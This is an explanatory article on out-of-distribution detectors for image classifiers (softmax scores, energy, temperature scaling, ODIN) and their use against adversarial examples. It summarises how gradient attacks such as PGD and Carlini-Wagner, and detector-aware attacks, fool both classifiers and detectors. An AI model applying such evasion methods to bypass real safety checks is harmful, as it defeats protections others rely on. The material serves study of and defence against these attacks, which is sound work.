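# Out-of-distribution detection as a defence against adversarial examples: softmax scores, temperature scaling and feature-space distance

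## What an input detector is asked to do

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks will give a photograph of a mushroom one of those three labels, sometimes with a high probability. People can also cause errors deliberately, by changing the pixels of a cat picture so slightly that a viewer notices nothing but the label switches to "truck".

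Out-of-distribution detection was first developed to catch inputs unlike the training data, such as a photo of a mushroom given to a classifier that was never trained on mushrooms. A detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and rejects those that score too high. Researchers later proposed using the same detector against adversarial examples, such as a photo of a cat altered to make the classifier mislabel it. A detector that catches the first kind of input may not catch the second.

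### From pixels to probabilities

Take a cat photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. It measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network starts from 3,072 numbers. Layer by layer it turns these into other numbers, its activations. The activations just before the final step are the *features*, written f(x) for an input x. They amount to a compact description of the picture, which training has shaped for telling the ten classes apart. From the features the network computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The *softmax* function then turns the logits z into probabilities over the C classes:

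p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the cat photograph logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 88% for cat, 12% for dog and 0.6% for truck. Logits of 104, 102 and 99 would give the same percentages, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It discards any information in their overall level, which is one reason to build detectors on the earlier stages. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) sort sixteen detectors by whether they use features, logits or probabilities. All sixteen are *post-hoc*, meaning that a developer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

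(A small trap when comparing papers: some authors count the softmax as the network's last layer, so that their "penultimate layer" holds the logits. For others the penultimate layer holds the features.)

### Unfamiliar inputs and attacked inputs

An *in-distribution* (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, such as a CIFAR-10 test image for a CIFAR-10 classifier. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, add the condition that the input's true label must lie outside the training classes, as with handwritten digits or mushrooms for CIFAR-10. Other authors use a looser definition that also includes inputs from the same classes with a different style or image quality.

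Some OOD inputs are much harder to spot than others. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) follows OpenOOD, a common benchmark suite, in distinguishing near-OOD data, which differ from the training data mainly in what they depict, from far-OOD data, which also differ visibly in kind. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, researchers often use CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs, other classes) as near-OOD and SVHN (house numbers) as far-OOD. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition have much the same goal but different rules. For example, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the unfamiliar classes in open-set recognition usually come from the same dataset as the familiar ones, whereas OOD tests usually use a different one.

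To make an *adversarial example*, an attacker starts with an ordinary input x and looks for a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels wrongly. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the label in advance, which is harder. The attacker may use any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the *perturbation budget* and the double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Most papers use one of two norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

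The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in L∞, which lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 levels on the usual 256-level scale, about 3% of the range. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 levels, the change has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. But an L2 budget of 1.74 also permits changes that the L∞ budget forbids, such as turning one black pixel white and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. A claim of robustness at a given ε is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the norm.

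### The score, the threshold and the premise

A detector consists of a score s(x) and a threshold τ. It accepts x if s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise, so its decision depends on x only through the score. The score can be the classifier's highest softmax probability or the negative distance between the input's features and those of the training images. Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means the input is unfamiliar.

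What happens after a rejection depends on who runs the system. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mentions refusing the input, asking a person to verify it, and adapting the model to the new data. A medical image would normally go to a doctor. Every detector also rejects some ordinary inputs, so whichever response is chosen, someone has to review those inputs or go without an answer.

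The defence against adversarial examples uses the same methods but also assumes that an attacked input will score as unfamiliar even though it looks normal to a person. This does not follow from the definitions. The altered cat image still depicts a cat, which is one of the training classes, so it is not an OOD input under the strict definition that Sehwag and colleagues use. The assumption could still hold because an attack adds pixel patterns that no camera produces, and these may push the activations outside the range seen with ordinary images. But the attack also drives the network towards the output it would give for a real truck, so the altered cat's features may come to resemble a truck's. Which of these happens has to be measured for each attack and score.

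Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and adversarial detection began in separate literatures, even when the same people worked on both. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established the highest softmax probability as the score that later OOD detectors have to beat. They mentioned adversarial examples only in a footnote pointing to a companion paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). There they acknowledged that attackers could already bypass a detector based on softmax outputs, though doing so made the alteration more visible. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one score for any input far from the training distribution "statistically or adversarially", and said they knew of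 no earlier detector that worked well on both kinds.

Some researchers would not want a detector to reject adversarial images of known classes. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense* counts the rejection of an adversarial cat image as a false alarm, because the image still belongs to a known class. It aims to distinguish ID from OOD inputs even when both are under attack. A detector that does very well by Lee and colleagues' standard can therefore do poorly by this one.

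### Two numbers for a detector

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen input that the detector should reject. If three ID inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two OOD inputs score 0.90 and 0.60, the ID input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Values below 50% do occur with attacked inputs, and mean that the inputs to be rejected usually score as *more* familiar than ID inputs.

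AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing scores but rather uninformative about a detector in use, which does need one. *FPR at 95%* (false positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when τ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of OOD inputs rejected at the same threshold, as TNR at 95% TPR, so a TNR of 90% is an FPR of 10%.

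Both definitions treat ID as the positive class, while papers on adversarial examples often do the reverse. Swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it changes the FPR at 95%, because the threshold then keeps 95% of the other class. FPR figures from papers that use different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Attacks and attackers

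Most of the published tests use one or more of six attacks. All six use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the network's output.

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes a single step: it moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
- BIM (basic iterative method) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size.
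- PGD (projected gradient descent) also takes repeated steps, usually from a random starting point near x, and after each one pulls the result back inside the budget. It is the standard yardstick.
- DeepFool treats the borders between classes as flat and looks for the shortest way across the nearest one.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the logit of a chosen wrong class the highest, by a margin that the attacker can set.
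- AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD.

The choice of attack matters more for a detector than for a classifier alone. DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner with the margin set to zero, look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their adversarial examples tend to lie just across a class boundary, where the classifier's top probability is low. PGD keeps changing the input after it has crossed the boundary, within a fixed perturbation budget, and often ends with the wrong class at nearly 100% probability. A detector that rejects inputs with a low top probability has a fair chance of catching the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples, but very little chance of catching those from PGD.

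The attacker's knowledge also matters, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. An attacker with no knowledge attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the detector's type and how it was trained but can't access the trained detector, so they build a substitute, attack that, and hope the resulting adversarial examples also fool the real one. An attacker with full knowledge has the detector's parameters and can compute gradients through it.

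These levels do not correspond to the more familiar terms black-box, gray-box and white-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the whole machine-learning system, including known defences. Many detector papers use the term for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector, which is the weakest of the three attackers in Carlini and Wagner's scheme.

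### Three tests that papers run together

Most OOD papers report how well a detector identifies unaltered OOD inputs. A claim that a detector stops attacks can be based on any of three further tests.

| Starting input | What the attack works on | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OOD, unaltered | nothing | ordinary OOD test |
| ID | the classifier's label | detector-unaware attack |
| ID | the classifier's label and the detector's score together | detector-aware (adaptive) attack |
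| OOD | the detector's score | altered OOD input |

Good performance on the ordinary OOD test does not guarantee good performance against attacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured both on fourteen CIFAR-10 networks. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.890 for detecting SVHN house numbers and 0.023 for detecting PGD attacks at 8/255. The second figure means that in nearly 98% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image had the higher softmax score. The ranking of detection scores can also reverse between the two tests. A score based on how far an image's features move under mild edits, such as a slight blur, reached 0.888 against the same attack but only 0.768 on SVHN, well below the softmax score.

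A detector that catches attacks designed without it in mind may fail when the attacker takes it into account. Carlini and Wagner re-created a published detector, a second network that learns to tell natural from adversarial images of handwritten digits. The detector was 98% accurate against an attacker who ignored it. When they added its output to the attack's objective, every attempt fooled both the detector and the classifier, with only about 10% more distortion than an attack on an unprotected classifier requires.

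A detector that withstands every attack designed with knowledge of it also withstands attacks designed without that knowledge, because an attacker who knows about the detector can ignore it. However, researchers cannot test every such attack, and Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way of writing the attacker's objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

An attacker can also start with an OOD input that the detector would probably reject, such as a picture of a mushroom, and adjust the pixels until the score clears the threshold. No label is correct for such an input, so accepting it is always a failure. Sehwag and colleagues found that detectors which caught close to 85% of unmodified OOD inputs missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. They also found that training classifiers on adversarial examples helped against altered ID inputs, but attacks on these classifiers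 produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often when they started from OOD inputs as when they started from ID inputs. Resistance to altered OOD inputs does not carry over to detector-aware attacks on ID inputs, because there the attacker starts on the accepted side of the threshold and only has to stay there while changing the label.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* describes another variant, in which the attacker makes an ordinary ID input look unfamiliar so that the detector rejects it. The label need not change. This doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it could overwhelm the people who review rejected inputs.

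Papers use "adversarially robust" to describe success in any of these tests. Lorenz and colleagues complain that the definition has been ambiguous. They distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, and test their sixteen detectors only against attacks on the classifier.

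## Scoring an input by its highest softmax probability

The simplest detector uses a number that the classifier computes anyway, the probability of its top class. This *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is

MSP(x) = exp(z_max) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

where z_1 to z_C are the logits and z_max is the largest of them. With ten classes the MSP lies between 10%, when all the logits are equal, and 100%. A developer builds the detector in three steps:

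1. Run the trained classifier on ID images from outside its training set and record the MSP of each. (Networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on, so training images would give too high a threshold.)
2. Set the threshold τ so that the detector accepts a chosen share of these images, usually 95%.
3. For each new input, take the label and the MSP from the same run of the classifier. Accept the label if the MSP is at least τ, and reject the input otherwise.

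This takes no OOD images, no retraining and almost no extra computation.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image the logits (6, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, 2, 1). The exponentials for the first image are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5, so its MSP is 403.4/413.5 = 0.976. The exponentials for the second are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 30.2, so its MSP is 20.1/30.2 = 0.665. A detector with τ = 0.9 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

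Because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, adding 3 to every logit of the second image, which gives (6, 5, 4), leaves its MSP at 0.665. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_max) brings out those differences:

MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_max − z_j)))

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one. Only the top logit's lead over each of the others counts.

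### The first tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP in 2016 by training a classifier on one dataset, mixing that dataset's test set with inputs from other sources, and measuring how well the score separated the two. For images, they used a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a small three-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also trained a model to label each word in Wall Street Journal articles with its part of speech.

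| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of the unfamiliar inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| MNIST | printed characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Newswire | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | weblog text | 61% | 93% |

The weblog result is close to chance. The tagger works word by word, so the detector has to classify each word as coming from a blog or not, and blogs resemble newswire more closely than tweets do. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked this test as atypically close to the training data, but unfamiliar inputs in real use may well be that close.

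One of their speech experiments shows a different weakness. They trained a network to identify the speech sound in a short slice of a recording, then added background noise to the test recordings. The noise barely affected the network's error rate, which was 29.7% on clean speech and averaged 30.4% on noisy speech. The MSP therefore changed little, and its AUROC was only 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise. An extra module, trained to recognise other kinds of noise, reached 98% and 95%. The MSP falls when an input makes the classes hard to tell apart, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs that don't have this effect.

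An ordinary CIFAR-10 image can also have a low MSP if it looks like both a cat and a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the MSP separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 93%. Flagging ambiguous images is useful in many applications, since someone should probably check a doubtful label whatever the cause. But users cannot tell from a rejection whether the image was unfamiliar or merely ambiguous.

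### A good ranking can be a poor probability

The MNIST classifier gave pure noise a mean confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability because noise depicts no digit. The detector still reached an AUROC of 90% because most real digits scored even higher.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three digits score 0.999, 0.998 and 0.97, and two noise images score 0.95 and 0.87. Every digit scores higher than both noise images, so the AUROC is 100%, even though the noise images average 0.91. Squaring all five scores or taking their logarithms would not change the AUROC. For the MSP to be a good probability, its values would also have to match the classifier's accuracy, so that about 91% of the images scoring about 0.91 are classified correctly. Inputs from outside the training classes can never be classified correctly, whatever their score.

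A developer should therefore set τ from recorded scores rather than from a guess such as "reject anything below 50%". Such guesses become less reliable as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes, complete uncertainty corresponds to an MSP of 1%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network had a mean MSP of 77% on Gaussian noise.

Rounding can make inputs with different MSPs tie. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, an MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads all the others by about 20. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, saw minor losses from this in one of the two network types they tested, and avoided them by multiplying the logits by 0.1 before the softmax. Comparing the sum Σ exp(−(z_max − z_j)) over the other classes instead preserves the original ranking. A smaller sum means a higher MSP, and very small sums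 do not round to the same value.

### Why confidence can be high far from the data

The exponential in the softmax is part of the explanation. With two classes, a lead of 1 in the logits gives the top class a probability of 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. An unfamiliar input gets a low MSP only if its top two or more logits are nearly equal, and ordinary training, which uses only ID images, doesn't directly encourage this.

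*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence becomes extreme far from the data for a large family of networks. The proof covers networks that combine rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, with the usual convolutional, pooling and residual layers.

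1. Fix which units are on and which are off. All that remains is multiplying by fixed weights and adding constants, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant: z_k = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k. Here v_k holds one weight per pixel value, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum.
2. Different inputs switch on different units. Each on-off pattern applies within its own flat-sided region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, because there are finitely many units, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
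3. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a straight ray. A ray that has left a convex region cannot re-enter it. As there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
4. In that last region the weights and constants no longer change, so z_k = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k. Plotted against α, each logit is a straight line with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩. If one class has the steepest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit.
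5. The MSP depends only on those leads. As they grow, every term exp(−(z_max − z_j)) shrinks to zero and the MSP tends to 1.

Step 4 fails if two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights v_k in any region, which they consider a very weak condition. Under this assumption, ties occur only for a negligible set of directions, so the result holds along almost every ray.

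Suppose the three logits in the last region are 0.5α, 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. At α = 10, the logits are 5, 4 and 3, and the MSP is 0.665. The MSP rises to 0.950 at α = 20, where the logits are 10, 7 and 4, and to 0.9999 at α = 50, where they are 25, 16 and 7. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this rise, because a larger α offsets the division. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other uncertainty measures, including some that combine several ReLU networks, also converge to fixed values in the limit.

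This happens because of the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so every class gets about the same probability. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) obtains a similar guarantee for ordinary classifiers by adding a second network that estimates the probability q that the input is in-distribution. The combined model multiplies the classifier's probabilities by q and spreads the remaining 1 − q evenly over the classes. All the weights in the second network's last layer must be negative, which keeps q from rising towards 1 far from the data. The method requires training with OOD images, so it is not a post-hoc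 fix.

### How much this matters for images

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem, which relies on scaling an image indefinitely, does not directly apply to valid images. To measure how much scaling was needed, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for their MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, but when they clipped the pixel values back to the permitted range, each of the four networks they tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

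But an image of this kind is mostly saturated pixels, and a camera seldom produces one. Pearce and colleagues are more optimistic about the MSP on unfamiliar photographs. They explain that training makes the later layers respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes, such as an animal's ears or a truck's wheels. An unrelated image contains few of these patterns, so its features tend to be weaker and to occur in unusual combinations. Weaker features bring the logits closer together, which lowers the MSP.

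Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random patterns to a network trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained traces of digit shapes. In a two-dimensional toy problem, by contrast, a network has almost nothing to extract from the input, and the easiest way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example, which is the case Hein and colleagues' proof covers. Pearce and colleagues argue that softmax has a worse reputation than it deserves because of such toy problems.

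They also tried to measure why the MSP fails. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, and entropy, a score that uses all the softmax probabilities, averaged 88.4%. A probability density fitted to the features of the training images averaged 92.6%. They attribute its gain of 4.2 points over entropy mainly to inputs whose features lie outside the training clusters but far from any class boundary, where the softmax is overconfident. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to 100%, to OOD images whose features coincide with those of training images. No score computed from the features or logits can detect these images. The 7.4 may be too high, because it also includes any error in the fitted density. Still, on these benchmarks the overconfidence in the proof appears to account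 for less of the shortfall than the overlap in features.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can still fail on ordinary photographs. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on SVHN house numbers. A threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

### Keeping the size of the logits

If OOD images tend to have weaker features, their logits should be smaller overall, and the MSP throws that information away. Two simple scores keep it. One is the *maximum logit*, z_max itself. The other is the *energy score*, based on the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

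LSE(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

LSE (log-sum-exp) is a smoothed maximum that always exceeds z_max, by at most log C. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) define the energy as −LSE in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, so low energy indicates a familiar input. A detector uses LSE as its score so that high scores are still accepted. The general formula includes a temperature, but they found that raising it above 1 made the detector worse.

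The table gives all three scores for the two images from the start of this section, the shifted logits (6, 5, 4), and one more case.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | LSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 2, 1) | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.665 | 3 | 3.41 |
| (6, 5, 4) | 0.665 | 6 | 6.41 |
| (3, −1, −2) | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |

All three scores rank (6, 2, 1) above (3, 2, 1), but they disagree about the last two rows. In a classifier whose three classes are similar dog breeds, (6, 5, 4) could be the logits for a photograph of a dog, and (3, −1, −2) the logits for an unfamiliar object that faintly resembles one breed. The MSP rates the object as much more familiar than the dog, while the maximum logit and LSE rank the dog higher.

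*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues for using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because a classifier with hundreds of classes often splits its probability between similar classes and so gives an ordinary image a low MSP. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are quite distinct, the maximum logit barely helped, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08% for the MSP. The average rose from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. The Places365 average somewhat overstates the benefit, because most of the gain came from computer-generated blobs and close-up textures. On photographs of scene types outside the 365, probably the most realistic of the five tests, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

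The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the largest logit minus the logsumexp (LSE) of all the logits, or log MSP = z_max − LSE. For the logits (3, 2, 1) this gives 3 − 3.41 = −0.41, the log of 0.665. Both terms tend to be higher for in-distribution inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and an image of a house number an MSP of 0.99, while their LSE values were 11.19 and 7.11.

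Across six OOD datasets, LSE lowered this type of network's average FPR at 95% from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, the FPR improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but the AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%. LSE can therefore be clearly better at the threshold a developer plans to use without being better across all thresholds. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the average FPR fell only from 80.4% to 73.6%, so the detector still accepted most OOD images.

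Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. They argue that training raises the correct logit on in-distribution images and lowers the others, and that the log-sum-exp of the logits (LSE) rises too because the largest logit dominates it. This is a reasonable explanation of why the score works, but it is not a guarantee, because ordinary training does not determine the value of LSE. The usual training loss is −log of the correct class's softmax probability, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits shifts LSE by that number and leaves the loss unchanged.

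A developer can also retrain the network to separate the energies of ID and OOD images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with an extra penalty on ID images whose energy was too high and on images from a large outside collection whose energy was too low. The average FPR dropped to 3.3%. The penalty needs two cut-offs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant-disease classifiers, sets them using the original network's energies for ID and OOD validation images.

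Some classes may have higher logits than others on average, which raises the log-sum-exp of the logits for any input that resembles them. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this without retraining by estimating each class's average logit from in-distribution data and subtracting it before computing the energy.

Keeping the size of the logits does not always help. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, point out that the three scores differ in how they treat the logits below the top one. High runners-up lower the MSP, raise LSE and leave the maximum logit unchanged. Which treatment works best depends on whether a given network's runners-up are higher for ID or for OOD images, and this varies. They compared the scores on ImageNet classifiers of different designs, with these results for FPR at 95%:

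| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | LSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Each of the three scores performs best in one comparison. All three are computed from the same logits, so a developer can easily test them side by side on the network that will be deployed, using OOD images as similar as possible to those it is likely to receive.

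The maximum logit and LSE do not solve the problem of distant inputs either. In the example with logits 0.5α, 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, both scores reach about 25 at α = 50 and keep rising. The same happens along any ray where the largest logit has a positive slope. The MSP approaches 1 on such a ray, but these two scores grow without bound, so a distant enough input can score as more familiar than every training image.

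## Temperature scaling and the ODIN detector

The MSP depends mostly on the top class's closest rivals, because the exponential in the softmax makes classes with much lower logits count for almost nothing. Dividing all the logits by the same number before the softmax changes how much each rival counts. This number is the *temperature*, T:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_C / T))

At T = 1, which gives the ordinary softmax, the logits (4, 2, −1) from the first example give probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.6%. They give 69%, 25% and 6% at T = 2, and 33.4%, 33.3% and 33.2% at T = 1000. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising T always makes a classifier's probabilities for a given input more even, by almost any measure of evenness. Raising T never changes the order of the probabilities, so the predicted label stays the same.

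Developers use temperature scaling for two purposes, which need very different temperatures. A mild temperature can make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy. With a very high temperature, up to 1000, the softmax outputs are no longer meaningful as probabilities, but they can better separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

### A mild temperature, to correct confidence

A classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy is *calibrated*. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks were usually overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can lower the loss only by making the network more confident, and its accuracy on new images does not rise to match.

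Their remedy was to fit a single temperature, T, by minimising the usual training loss on labelled ID images from outside the training set. The network's weights stay frozen, so the search for T takes a fraction of a second.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" measures calibration error by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Temperature scaling reduced this error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted numbers, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the validation images.

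Fitting T can go wrong if the validation set is small. When the classifier gets every validation image right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the classifier's confidence towards 100% on every input. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding values of T below 1 as a simple safeguard.

Temperature scaling does not ensure that a classifier's confidence is reliable on unfamiliar inputs, because the temperature is fitted using only in-distribution images. An animal classifier that is right on 95% of the animal photos it labels with 95% confidence can still label a mushroom as an animal with 95% confidence.

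### Why a very high temperature helps detection

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used temperature for detection. Their detector, ODIN, scores an input by its highest softmax probability at a high temperature, after a small change to the input that the next part explains. Write S(x; T) for the highest probability at temperature T. A short derivation gives the ranking that S produces when T is large:

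1. For a small number u, exp(u) is approximately 1 + u. When T is much larger than the logits, each exp(z_j / T) is therefore approximately 1 + z_j / T.
2. The top of the softmax fraction becomes 1 + z_max / T. The bottom, a sum over C classes, becomes C × (1 + z̄ / T), where z̄ is the mean of all C logits.
3. Dividing one by the other, and dropping terms that shrink as fast as 1/T², gives S(x; T) ≈ (1/C) × (1 + (z_max − z̄) / T).
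4. C and T are the same for every input, so S ranks inputs by z_max − z̄, the gap between the top logit and the mean logit.

The logits (5, 4, −6) and (3, 1, 1) show how temperature scaling can reverse a ranking. The largest logit is 4 above the mean of 1 in the first set, and 1.33 above the mean of 1.67 in the second.

| Temperature | S for (5, 4, −6) | S for (3, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
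| 2 | 0.621 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.447 | 0.379 |
| 1000 | 0.3347 | 0.3338 |

At T = 1 the first input scores lower because its second-highest logit is only 1 below the highest. The third, 11 below the highest, has almost no effect. At high temperatures every class counts equally, so the large lead over the third class outweighs the small lead over the second. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.4.

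Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real images. Their CIFAR-10 network gave a photograph of a dog a high logit for dog, a nearly equal one for cat, and much lower ones for car and truck. An OOD image also had one high logit, but its other logits were all close together. In-distribution images often resemble one or two other classes and differ sharply from the rest. This resemblance lowers their MSP, even though it suggests that they are in-distribution.

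Their own explanation keeps one more term of the approximation. Let U₁ be the top logit's average lead over the other classes and U₂ the average of the squared leads. For large T, S ranks inputs by U₁ − U₂ / (2T). On their networks U₁ tended to be higher for ID images, which helps the detector. Among images with the same U₁, U₂ also tended to be higher for ID images, which hurts it because of the minus sign. Raising T shrinks the harmful term. Once that term is negligible, raising T further changes nothing, and they saw little improvement above T = 100. (U₁ is the gap z_max − z̄ multiplied by C/(C − 1), so both give the same ranking.)

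This approximation holds only when T is large compared with the leads. At T = 5 it ranks (3, 1, 1) above (5, 4, −6), although their exact scores are 0.427 and 0.518, respectively. For small T, the dominance of the closest rival is the better explanation.

A developer who wants the ranking at very high temperatures can skip the softmax and compute z_max − z̄, the largest logit minus the mean logit. This also avoids having to set a threshold between nearly identical scores. With ten classes and T = 1000, a difference of 10 gives a softmax score of about 0.101 and a difference of zero gives 0.100, so a threshold rounded to two decimals could not separate the two.

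Unlike the maximum logit and the energy score, the gap and the MSP do not depend on the overall level of the logits. The derivation also suggests why Liu and colleagues found that a higher temperature made their energy score worse. As T grows, the energy score approaches a ranking of inputs by their mean logit, in which the top logit counts no more than any other.

With a two-class classifier, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, tuning the temperature T cannot improve detection. If the top logit exceeds the other by d, the maximum softmax score is S = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)). For any fixed T, a larger d gives a larger S, so changing T does not reorder the inputs, and the AUROC and the FPR at 95% TPR stay the same.

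### ODIN's change to the input

ODIN also changes each image slightly before scoring it, in the direction that raises its score. The full procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the image x and note the top class.
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every colour value by ε in the direction that raises S: x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
4. Run the classifier on x̃ and compute S(x̃; T).
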